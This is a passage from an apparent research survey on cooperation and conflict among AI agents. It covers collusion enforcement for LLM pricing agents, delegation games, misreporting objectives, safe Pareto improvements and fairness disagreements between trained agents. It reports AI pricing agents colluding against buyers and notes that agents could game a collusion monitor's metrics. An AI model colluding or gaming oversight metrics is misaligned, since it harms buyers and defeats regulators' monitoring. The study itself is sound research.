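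The principle is that collusion should not pay. Let p be the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, S the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. The penalty is a sufficient deterrent if

pS ≥ Δπ.

If collusion earns an extra 100 per round and has a one-in-four chance of triggering a penalty, the average loss when a penalty is triggered must be at least 400 to offset the gain. A governance graph relies on agents' selfishness to discourage collusion by making it unprofitable, just as a contract or a mediator can encourage cooperation by making it profitable.

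Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how far each firm specialised in one product and how concentrated the sales of each product were, relative to competition:

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
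| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in every pairing, including three that combined different models. The ban had almost no effect on average, but it reduced collusion with Grok and coincided with more collusion between GPT-5 Mini firms. Yet when Keppo and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini not to collude, it dropped its prices to near cost.

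Differences between the two games may explain the contradiction. A seller that wants to avoid colluding on price can charge less. In the Cournot market, however, a firm may see concentrating on the product it makes more cheaply as sensible, even when doing so divides the market. The two instructions were also worded differently. Together, the experiments suggest that a ban in the prompt can be very effective, but that nobody should rely on one without testing it with the specific model and market.

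A company would also have a strong incentive to delete the instruction, because it made GPT-5-mini give up legitimate profit along with the collusive kind. Two sellers that charge 1.04 earn only about a tenth of what they would earn under ordinary competition. Keppo and colleagues add that a regulator may be unable to verify what a company's prompt contains. Unlike the instruction, enforcement does not depend on the company's goodwill.

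The enforcement results are also limited because the monitoring program watched concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determined the grade. Firms could have learned to keep those numbers down without giving buyers a better deal. Total profit fell by 16% compared with no rule, but fines may account for part of that drop, so it does not measure how much buyers gained. The firms under enforcement also received regular notices about what the monitor was looking for and how to recover their standing, which are more specific than a general ban. A fourth condition with the notices but no penalties would separate the effect of the notices from that of the penalties.

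The program also had to impose penalties, not just threaten them. In a grim-trigger equilibrium, punishment is never needed, but here 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction, and the program issued 427 fines. Punishing firms repeatedly requires an operator with the power to do so. The institution also relied on thresholds that the researchers set using the simulation's competitive and monopoly benchmarks, which a regulator of a real market would have to estimate.

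### One human among the sellers

Collusion may also fail because not every seller uses an agent. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study this with a mathematical model of a market. Prices range from 0 to 1, the seller with the lowest price gets all the buyers, and supplying them costs nothing. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can keep the price at 1. Then one seller switches off its agent and sets prices by hand.

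Collina and colleagues assume that this human seller follows a no-regret strategy, meaning that in the long run they earn about as much as they would have by always charging the best single price, given what the others charged. This is a modest requirement that a seller could meet by mostly choosing prices that have worked well so far.

The price must then fall if there are many sellers, for the following reason:

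1. With N sellers sharing a total profit of at most 1, a typical seller earns about 1/N. Call this amount c.
2. Because the agents were in equilibrium, the seller cannot earn more than c by switching to manual pricing.
3. A fixed price p earns p in every round in which all the other sellers charge more than p. Since no fixed price can earn more than c on average, this can happen in at most a fraction c/p of the rounds.
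4. The others' lowest price is therefore rarely high. Adding up these limits over all possible prices gives an average of at most c × (1 + ln(1/c)), which is (1 + ln N)/N when c is 1/N.

With two sellers, this limit is 0.85, so the human has little effect on the price. It falls to 0.52 with five sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues also construct equilibria in which the price stays about this high after the switch, so the limit cannot be lowered much.

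One exception to this result is that the price can stay near 1 if the seller that switches is the one that earned the most. In the example that Collina and colleagues construct, this seller was already slightly undercutting the others while they held their prices at 1, and a human in its place does the same. The DeepSeek sellers in Lee's markets similarly profited from a high price that others maintained. Collina and colleagues conclude that regulators might achieve more by checking how the less profitable sellers set their prices than by focusing on the most profitable one.

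The second exception arises if the AI agents detect the human and adjust. The argument above assumes that they keep the strategies they chose before the switch, and those strategies limit what a deviating seller can earn. If the agents form a new equilibrium around the human, they can keep the price near 1 with any number of sellers. Language-model agents seem more likely to adapt than programs with a fixed strategy, because they reread the recent history before every decision.

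High prices are harder to sustain with several human sellers. With M of them, the average price cannot exceed M/e^(M − 1), whatever the AI agents do. This limit is about 0.74 with two human sellers, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five.

Evidence from real markets is broadly compatible with this. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that in local markets with two German petrol stations, profit margins rose when both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This effect is larger than the theory requires with two sellers, but the theory allows it.

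Human sellers hold prices down here without any ban or fine, but a policy that relied on them would have to give them a reason to keep setting prices themselves. In the equilibrium that Collina and colleagues start from, no seller can expect to gain by switching off its agent.

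## When owners choose their agents' objectives strategically

A company that cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by giving its agent a different goal. The agent will then make choices that look like mistakes, but other agents may respond in ways that raise the company's profit by more than the mistakes reduce it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses the term *delegation games* for situations in which several principals hand decisions to machines that interact on their behalf. While the agents play one game, their owners play another by choosing the agents' objectives.

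### Rewarding sales instead of profit

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed this choice for company owners and human managers, but the calculation is the same for software. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. Suppose the price is 2 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. Each owner tells its manager to maximise

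α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue.

At α = 1, the manager maximises profit. Revenue excludes costs, so a manager with α = 0.75 behaves as though each unit cost only 0.75, and produces more.

If only the first owner puts some weight on revenue, that owner's best choice is α = 0.75. If both owners choose strategically, they settle on α = 0.8.

| Owners' instructions | Outputs | Price minus cost | Profits |
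|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask for profit | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9, 1/9 (0.111 each) |
| Only the first rewards sales | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/16 (0.125 and 0.063) |
| Both reward sales | 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25, 2/25 (0.080 each) |

Overproduction alone would lower the first owner's profit. If the second manager had kept producing 1/3, the first manager would have produced 0.46 and earned the owner 0.095, less than 0.111. The owner gains because the second manager's best reply to a more aggressive rival is to cut output to 1/4.

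The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gains by rewarding sales, but when both do, each earns less than if neither had. An owner can't gain by returning to a pure profit goal while its rival stays at α = 0.8, because it would earn only 0.071. Buyers benefit because the price falls.

Fershtman and Judd model a single round, partly because repetition would add many more equilibria. But if these two owners could see each other's instructions and revise them every round, the grim-trigger calculation would apply to them too. They could sustain instructions to maximize profit alone at any discount factor of about 0.31 or higher.

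The distortion arises in markets with few sellers. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no reason to distort its agent's objective, and Fershtman and Judd show that the incentive vanishes as the number of firms grows.

### Why price competition reverses the result

When firms compete on price, each owner wants its manager to be less aggressive, because raising one firm's price makes it profitable for the rival to raise its price too. The owner therefore sets α above 1, which penalises sales, and the manager charges more than a profit maximiser would.

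For example, suppose each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own margin (price minus cost) plus half its rival's margin.

| Owners' instructions | Margins | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both ask for profit | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.444, 0.444 |
| Only the first penalises sales | 0.714, 0.679 | 0.446, 0.460 |
| Both penalise sales | 0.727, 0.727 | 0.463, 0.463 |

Both owners now gain from the distortion, at buyers' expense. When only the first owner changes its instructions, the second gains more, much as the DeepSeek sellers did in Lee's experiment. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

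The price example also shows that collusion can arise without any punishment strategy. Each manager plays its best reply in a single round, given its objective. A regulator looking for retaliation by the managers would find none, because their restraint comes from their instructions.

### What the rival has to observe and believe

These results require each manager to know the other's objective. In the quantity example, if the second manager believed that its rival was maximising profit, it would keep producing 1/3, and the first owner would earn less profit by distorting its own manager's objective.

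Announcing the objective may not be enough either, because an owner can lie. Suppose the first owner announces α = 0.75 but privately tells its manager to maximise profit. If the second manager believes the announcement and produces 1/4, the first manager maximises profit by producing 3/8, which earns 0.141 instead of 0.125. The first owner gains by lying, so the second manager has reason to ignore any announcement it can't check.

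Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption that managers know each other's incentives by arguing that firms rarely change their managers' contracts and that managers would learn these incentives through repeated play. The first argument is weaker for AI agents, since an owner can rewrite a prompt in seconds. Fershtman and Judd also suggest that an owner could hire someone known to favour the desired behaviour. Similarly, an owner could deploy a model with a known disposition. Rivals could study the model by running it themselves, but they would still need evidence that the owner is using it.

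A rival can also protect itself by fixing its output in advance. If the second owner commits to an output of 1/3, its manager cannot cut output in response, so the first owner gains nothing by rewarding sales. When demand is certain, it is also an equilibrium for both owners to fix their outputs at 1/3, and both earn more that way. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners will avoid fixed outputs when demand is uncertain because they want managers to adapt. That flexibility also leaves an agent open to manipulation, because a rival owner can make the agent cut output by rewarding its own manager for sales.

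### Misreporting payoffs to a learning agent

An agent that learns from play can respond to its rival's objective without knowing what that objective is. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who enter private information, such as their production costs, into learning agents that then play many rounds for them. The agents are no-regret learners, like the human seller in Collina and colleagues' model, but they learn from payoffs calculated from the numbers their users entered. The users' real payoffs depend on the true numbers, and Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether a user can gain by entering false ones.

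One of their examples is the quantity competition above at half the scale, with a price of 1 minus total output and a unit cost of 1/2. If both users report their true cost, each earns 1/36 per round. A user who reports a cost of 3/8 while the other is honest earns 1/32. When both report strategically, each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50.

These profits are a quarter of those in the managers' example, but here nobody has to disclose an objective. The other agent learns through play that producing less works better for it. A user cannot fake this signal with an announcement, because the other agent responds to what its rival produces.

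If the firms' costs differ enough, the lower-cost firm can drive the other out of the market by understating its own cost, and then earns at least as much as under honest reporting. When both firms stay, neither earns more than it would if both were honest.

Misreporting can also help both users. In another example, the first user gets these payoffs:

| | Other agent plays left | Other agent plays right |
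|---|---|---|
| **First user's agent plays top** | 1 | 3 |
| **First user's agent plays bottom** | 2 | 4 |

Bottom always gives the first user 1 more than top, so an honestly instructed agent learns to play it. The other agent's best reply is left, which gives the first user 2. But the other agent would reply to top with right. If the first user claims that the 1 in the table is a 5, its agent starts playing top half the time, and the other agent plays right in three quarters of the rounds. With larger exaggerations, the first user's average payoff approaches 3.5. The second user can then gain by misreporting too, and the users end up with payoffs close to 3 and 4, which is better for both than honesty.

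The third kind of game resembles matching pennies, and here the users' lies cancel out.

| Game | Both honest | Only the first user misreports | Both misreport in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has a dominant action | 2 | Up to 3.5 | About 3 |
| Quantity competition | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Variant of matching pennies | 0.20 | 0.33, for example | 0.20 |

The payoffs in this table are the first user's averages.

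Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honestly reporting objectives to agents is unstable if a user with a dominant action would get a different outcome by publicly committing to its best action before the other side moves. The data trade doesn't meet this condition. If A's agent commits to careful work, B's agent still does better by being careless, and A gets 0. Misreporting therefore doesn't prevent mutual defection between no-regret agents in the data trade.

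A market's rules can have the opposite effect on users from the one its designer intended. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In a companion paper, however, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of learning agents do have a reason to misreport this value to their agents. Users prefer to report honestly in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid and people who bid for themselves bid less than the item is worth to them.

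The theory describes agents that follow a fixed learning rule and do not reason about why their rival behaves as it does. A language-model agent might recognise overproduction as an attempt to push it out, and retaliate. Its owner would also have less control over the distortion, since several models in the experiments by Huynh and colleagues followed a stated payoff objective only loosely. The results therefore apply most directly to specialised software, such as programs that bid for advertising.

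### One provider advising many clients

The strategic player may also be the company behind the model. Online advertisers, for example, already leave their bidding to platforms, and one platform may represent several buyers competing for the same space. Shaki and colleagues study providers that each advise a fixed share of a large population. Clients meet at random and follow the advice they receive, without knowing which provider advises the other side. Each provider tries to maximise its clients' average payoff.

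Their main example is a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −2 each for cooperation and −4 each for defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5. One provider advises 90% of clients and the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect:

- A client of the large provider usually meets another cooperator and averages 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.
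- A client of the small provider usually meets somebody it can exploit and averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider cannot do better than to advise cooperation, because most of the harm from defection would fall on its own clients. They would average −4 if it told everybody to defect, and −2.7 if it told one side of each meeting to cooperate and the other to defect. Everyone does better than under universal defection, but a client of the small provider gains 3.6 and a client of the large one only 1.7.

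Here a single decision-maker controls both sides of most meetings, whereas in the similarity argument of Kundu and colleagues, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. If each provider advised only one side, such as the buyers, the possible outcomes would be those of the ordinary game, and everybody would defect.

The equilibrium depends on clients not acting on their own incentives. Any client of the large provider could raise its average from −2.3 to −0.4 by ignoring the advice or changing provider. With these payoffs, the large provider would lose its reason to advise cooperation once enough clients switched to bring its share below one half, if the other provider kept advising defection. Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption that clients comply as an approximation, citing evidence that people often follow AI advice against their own judgement. They leave changing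 shares to future work.

Whether a larger share of the players helps a provider's clients depends on the game. In a game that rewards the majority's choice, the larger provider's clients do better. In another game, which rewards groups of exactly four, a provider that advises four of the ten players does better per client than one that advises five.

When the providers meet repeatedly, a version of the original folk theorem applies. Patient providers can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, in an approximate equilibrium where no provider could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

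The difficulty in the proof is deciding whom to punish. If slightly too many clients defect, the providers can see it, but they don't know who advised them. The solution is to inspect one provider at a time:

1. The provider under inspection usually follows the plan but makes occasional test moves at random times.
2. If a departure from the plan is too large for that provider to have caused alone, somebody else must have deviated, and the inspection moves to the next provider.
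3. If departures are small enough to come from that provider but too frequent to be test moves, the others punish it for a while.

The theorem does not determine how the providers divide the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the large provider can guarantee itself −2.3, and the small one −4. Universal cooperation gives each provider −2, which is better than either guarantee, so it is sustainable. An arrangement in which the small provider's clients defect every other round is also sustainable, and it gives averages of −2.15 for the large provider and −1.2 for the small one. The small provider would prefer to keep the single-round equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium under repetition.

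### Safe Pareto improvements

The owners and users in the earlier examples could calculate how the agents would respond to each objective. But when the agents' game has several equilibria, owners may be unable to predict the outcome or may disagree about it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two owners facing a game of Chicken may each expect their own side to win. Although they cannot both be right, neither would then accept a compromise.

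Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, suggest a way around such disagreement. The owners tell their agents to play a modified game that leaves every owner at least as well off as the original game would have, however the agents would have played it. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and this one is "safe" because it doesn't depend on predicting which equilibrium the agents would have reached.

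In one example, two countries want the same desert. Each sends a representative with an army, who can demand the land or hold back. The countries could also send representatives without armies, but an unarmed country gets a payoff of −5 against an armed one, so neither would disarm alone. They could, however, jointly instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat both demanding the land as though it still meant war.

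| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs as the unarmed representatives must count them | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have clashed, each country now gets 1 instead of −3; otherwise nothing changes. In the equilibrium where each representative demands the land with probability 1/4, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know that the representatives would play this equilibrium.

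Each country's instruction must depend on the other's. A country that disarmed unconditionally would invite invasion, so each country instructs its representative to arm and demand the land unless the other country has given the matching instruction. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that owners can adopt any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium if their instructions can refer to each other, provided that each owner would have received at least its minmax payoff without the improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that a third party can use similar reasoning to decide which game others should play.

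### The assumptions behind "safe"

The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never choose an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

The second assumption is doubtful for language models. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention focal points as a possible objection, since an action's name can make it stand out. They reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game. But in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, changing only the prompt's layout had a large effect on how often GPT-5.2 agents cooperated. Such agents may also bargain differently when they read that unarmed envoys have replaced armies.

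Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that repetition conflicts with the first assumption, because patient agents may keep choosing an action that is always worse than another in a single round. Owners of agents that meet repeatedly would therefore have to apply the method to a one-off decision that covers all of the agents' interactions.

For example, suppose two patient agents bargain once, at the start, over which pattern to follow. Each can insist on the alternating pattern that favours its own side, or yield:

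| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both agents insist, the talks fail and they defect from then on, which gives each owner a payoff of 1. The owners could agree that after a failure the agents will instead cooperate every other day, which gives each owner 2, but that the agents must bargain as though failure still gave 1. Neither owner is then worse off than without the agreement, whatever the agents would have done.

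### Why owners might still refuse

In this example, each owner has a reason to cheat. If A's agent counts failure at its true value of 2, insisting is always its best choice, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other agent yields, and 2 instead of 1.5 if the other agent insists. If both owners secretly give their agents the true value, the talks always fail and each owner gets 2, whereas they might have had 3 each without the agreement.

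A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, treats this as an open problem. An owner will want assurance that the other side's agent demands no more than it would have if the owner had refused to take part. That is hard to verify because it depends on how the agent would have behaved in a situation that never arises.

One proposal is to give the agent a surrogate goal, so that it really cares about some harmless substitute for the original loss. The other side would then only have to verify the goal, and an agent that cares about the substitute would have no reason to raise its demands. Whether this would work is one of the agenda's research questions.

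Another approach keeps the agents' original bargaining programs and adds a second stage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when bargaining leads to a wasteful outcome. If the programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this work gives conditions under which each owner would individually choose such a program. These conditions include assumptions about what owners believe about those who refuse to take part, and the ability to check exactly how another program would have responded to different opponents.

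Even when a safe improvement works, it is only an improvement on the default instructions, and other instructions may be better for the owner. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theory's justification. In the bargaining example, A's owner might prefer to commit its agent publicly to insisting. If B's owner believes the commitment, B's best reply is to yield, and A gets 4.

### How often they exist and who gains

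In many games, no safe Pareto improvement is available through instructions alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore let the owners make payments to each other as well. Their agents play a symbolic copy of the game, called a token game, and the result determines what the owners actually do and pay. In one version of Chicken, the payoffs change as follows:

| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the token game |
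|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only the first dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

The first player's new payoff is always 1.2 plus 0.8 times the old one, so its agent has the same incentives as before. The second player neither gains nor loses. A safe improvement can therefore give one side the whole benefit, as an exploitative equilibrium does, but without making the other side worse off.

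An outside investor can help when payments between the players are not enough. In a symmetric version of Chicken, every outcome pays a total of 6 except mutual daring, which pays −18. The players can promise always to choose an outcome worth 6, and to pay each other and the investor so that their own payoffs still match the result of the token game. If both agents dare in the token game, the investor receives the difference of 24. An investor who thinks the chance of this is 1 in 36 would pay up to 2/3 for the promise. Only the investor needs to estimate this probability. The players share the investor's payment whatever happens, so it doesn't change their incentives.

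Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to see how common safe improvements are. Token games with payments allowed safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the average gain was larger.

Many games have several safe improvements, and the owners may disagree about which to adopt. If each owner insists on the one it prefers, they are back in the kind of bargaining that the method was meant to avoid. In the random games, payments made safe improvements more common but generally also made it harder to choose among them, because money lets one owner gain directly at the other's expense.

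## When agents follow different standards of fairness

Two owners can both want a fair deal and still get nothing, because they may disagree about which deal is fair. Suppose the companies in the data trade need a common file format. One format is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, and another is worth 2 to each. If the agents use different formats, neither company can read what it receives. The agents only have to pick the same format, and neither can gain by cheating, but A prefers the first format and B prefers the second.

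Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a game with these payoffs. They call it asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | B picks Bach | B picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

They call a game a bargaining problem if it has several efficient equilibria and the parties prefer different ones. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-optimal) if nobody can get more without somebody else getting less. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also fits this definition, since equal cooperation and the alternating pattern with payoffs of 4 and 1.5 are both efficient and A prefers the alternating pattern. But few people would call that pattern fair, whereas in the concert game each side has a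 reasonable argument for its favourite.

### Three ways to rank the outcomes

A welfare function gives each outcome one score for all players together. Stastny and colleagues treat two requirements as uncontroversial: the highest-scoring outcome should be efficient, and swapping the players' names should not change the score. These requirements alone exclude some equilibria. For example, if one equilibrium gave the two players payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, the second would have a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum payoff, so no impartial function would favour it.

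Many functions pass both tests. Three common ones use each player's payoff, or its gain over what it would get if bargaining failed (here 0):

- The utilitarian function adds the two payoffs.
- The egalitarian function takes the smaller of the two gains.
- The Nash function multiplies the gains.

The players can also let a coin decide, provided both see the same toss.

| Outcome | Average payoffs (A, B) | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
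|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both pick Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A fair coin decides | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each function ranks a different outcome first. No biased coin would score higher than the fair one under the Nash function.

A fair coin flip settles the symmetric version of the game, in which the two concerts pay 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. It gives each player 2.5 on average, and no outcome has a higher total, minimum or product. Swapping the players' names leaves that game unchanged, so an impartial welfare function favours neither player, and equal chances are an obvious focal point. In the asymmetric game, the coin flip is only one of the possible proposals, and it gives A twice as much as B on average.

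Part of the dispute is about units. If we count A's payoffs in units twice as large, the two concerts give payoffs of 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, and the game becomes symmetric. The egalitarian function then ranks the coin first, and the utilitarian function scores all three outcomes equally. The Nash function ranks the coin first in either case, because changing one player's units multiplies every score by the same number. That is an advantage when nobody can say how a unit of A's payoff compares with a unit of B's. But under the Nash function, one player may end up worse off when there is more to share. None of the four functions that Stastny and colleagues review has all the properties they list as desirable.

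If the owners train their agents on different welfare functions, the agents are in what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models how the agents' owners, or principals, choose which agents to deploy. The principals each deploy one learning agent at the same time, and the agents act for them from then on. A principal's move in this "learning game" is a learning algorithm, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed into its next action. Clifton assumes that every agent pursues exactly what its principal wants, so any failure must come from how the agents interact.

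Ideally, the outcome would score well on a welfare function that all the principals accept, and no principal would gain by deploying a different agent, so the agreement would be self-enforcing. This is hard to achieve because, by the folk theorem, many combinations of agents are in equilibrium.

Clifton illustrates the danger with an asymmetric game of Chicken that the agents play forever. When only A swerves, A gets −1.5 and B gets 2. When only B swerves, A gets 5 and B gets −1. A crash is worse for each of them than swerving. Patient agents could follow either of these plans in equilibrium, with a long punishment for anyone who departs from it:

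| Plan | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns swerving | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| In every 19 rounds, A swerves 12 times and B 7 times | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Suppose A's developer chose the first plan because it treats the drivers alike, and B's developer chose the second because it gives them equal payoffs. A goes straight in half of the rounds and B in 12 out of 19. These shares add up to more than one, so the agents must sometimes crash. Each then treats the crash as a breach by the other and begins its punishment. Both agents are doing what would have been best against the partner they were designed for. Their losses depend on how bad a crash is, and we can make it as bad as we like, so two agents that each play an equilibrium strategy can do arbitrarily badly together.

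Agreeing on a welfare function would not be enough to prevent this. If both developers choose to take turns but each has its agent go straight in the odd rounds, the agents crash every other round. Clifton concludes that developers cannot establish an agent's safety by testing it in isolation. Two teams could each train a population of agents that treat one another fairly, and agents from different populations could still clash.

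### Different beliefs about a threat

Clifton's second problem concerns what agents believe before they have evidence about each other. Suppose one agent threatens to do something destructive unless another hands over some resources. The threatener may have bound itself to carry out the threat, or it may be bluffing, and the target cannot tell which. If the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, it should give in when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener has bound itself.

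A threatener that can bind itself to carrying out a threat will do so only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it thinks the target sees a 30% chance that the threat will be carried out, but the target actually sees a 5% chance. The threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. This couldn't happen if they shared an estimate and knew it, because the target would give in at 30%, and at 5% the threatener would expect a refusal and make no threat.

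Game theorists usually assume that agents start with the same beliefs, which they call a common prior. Agents from different developers may not have one. Torges notes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that an agent's prior beliefs could depend on the random numbers used to start its training or on the partners it trained with. Experience may not correct these beliefs, because observing an agent often reveals little about its private information.

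Clifton suggests that the principals agree beforehand on a formula that computes the estimate from data both agents can see. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work, because the target would understate its belief to seem less likely to give in. A common estimate would prevent the destruction, but it could still leave the target exploited, since the target still pays 10 when the estimate is 30%.

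### Is the real problem not knowing the partner?

Rohin Shah, summarising Clifton's post for the Alignment Newsletter, objected to this way of dividing up the problem. He thought the basic problem was that the best action depends on who the partner is, and an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. He saw equilibria and priors as special cases of this. He also worried that the formal framing would encourage solutions that work only for ideal agents.

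Clifton agreed that knowing the partner is important, but replied that principals, unlike strangers, design the agents and so could in theory coordinate to make sure the agents know each other. Shah answered that principals who could coordinate that closely would deploy one agent instead of two. Another participant raised the intermediate case, in which principals can settle a few things in advance but far fewer than all the situations their agents might face. Clifton also defended the formal version, saying it shows that the problem persists even when every agent reasons perfectly.

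Shah's description covers more cases, including partners that make mistakes. In the concert game, knowing the partner ends the deadlock but favors an agent known to be inflexible. If B knows that A will pick Bach whatever happens, B's best reply is to pick Bach too and accept a payoff of 1.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested how often agents from separate training runs clash. They used two games in which cooperation has one obvious meaning, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, and an asymmetric bargaining problem of each kind. They trained agents with two methods that had produced cooperation in earlier research:

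- LOLA, the opponent-shaping method, has no explicit welfare function.
- Their version of tit-for-tat takes a welfare function as an input. It learns a pair of cooperative strategies that maximise this function and a separate strategy for punishing a partner that departs from them. For simplicity, they used the utilitarian function and an inequality-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total.

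In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated just as those trained together did. The concert game went very differently. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, report these averages per round:

| Agents | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
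| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequality-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Judging by their payoffs, LOLA agents picked the same concert in about 90% of rounds when they had trained together, but in only 45% when they had not. Different runs had settled on always Bach, always Stravinsky or alternating. These outcomes match the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash solutions, although nobody had given the agents a standard of fairness.

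The tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions failed to coordinate in every round. The result was the same whichever agent held which standard, so self-interest can't explain it. When A was inequality-averse and B was utilitarian, A kept choosing Stravinsky and B kept choosing Bach. Each chose the concert its partner preferred, and both got nothing. Either could have raised its own payoff by switching, so this was not an equilibrium. The algorithm responded only to defections, and it did not count the mismatch as one.

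In the asymmetric coin game, agents mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating. Two coins appear on the grid at a time. The agents can collect one of them only by stepping on it together, and only one agent can collect the other. Always collecting the joint coin gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. An inequality-averse agent therefore expects the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a coin alone, but a utilitarian agent may treat this as defection and punish it.

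### Agents that can switch standards

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. Each agent starts with one function from its list and draws again if its partner seems to be following another. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither standard. The researchers call agents that can change standards this way norm-adaptive.

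The table shows how agents from separate runs did in the asymmetric coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was as good as possible under at least one of the two functions.

| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequality-averse only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
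| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One clash between rigid agents produced a score of only 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first agent flexible raised it to 0.91. But different standards don't always lead to conflict. When the agents swapped standards, they scored 0.92 even though both were rigid, presumably because the disadvantaged player was now utilitarian and never claimed a coin for itself.

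These experiments show that agents with reasonable standards can fail completely, but not how often deployed agents would. The agents were small, they had only two standards to choose from, and they knew each other's payoffs exactly. Stastny and colleagues also discarded training runs in which a supposedly utilitarian agent had learned the egalitarian outcome in the concert game. If owners kept their payoffs private, agents would find it harder to tell a different idea of fairness from greed.

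### The price of flexibility

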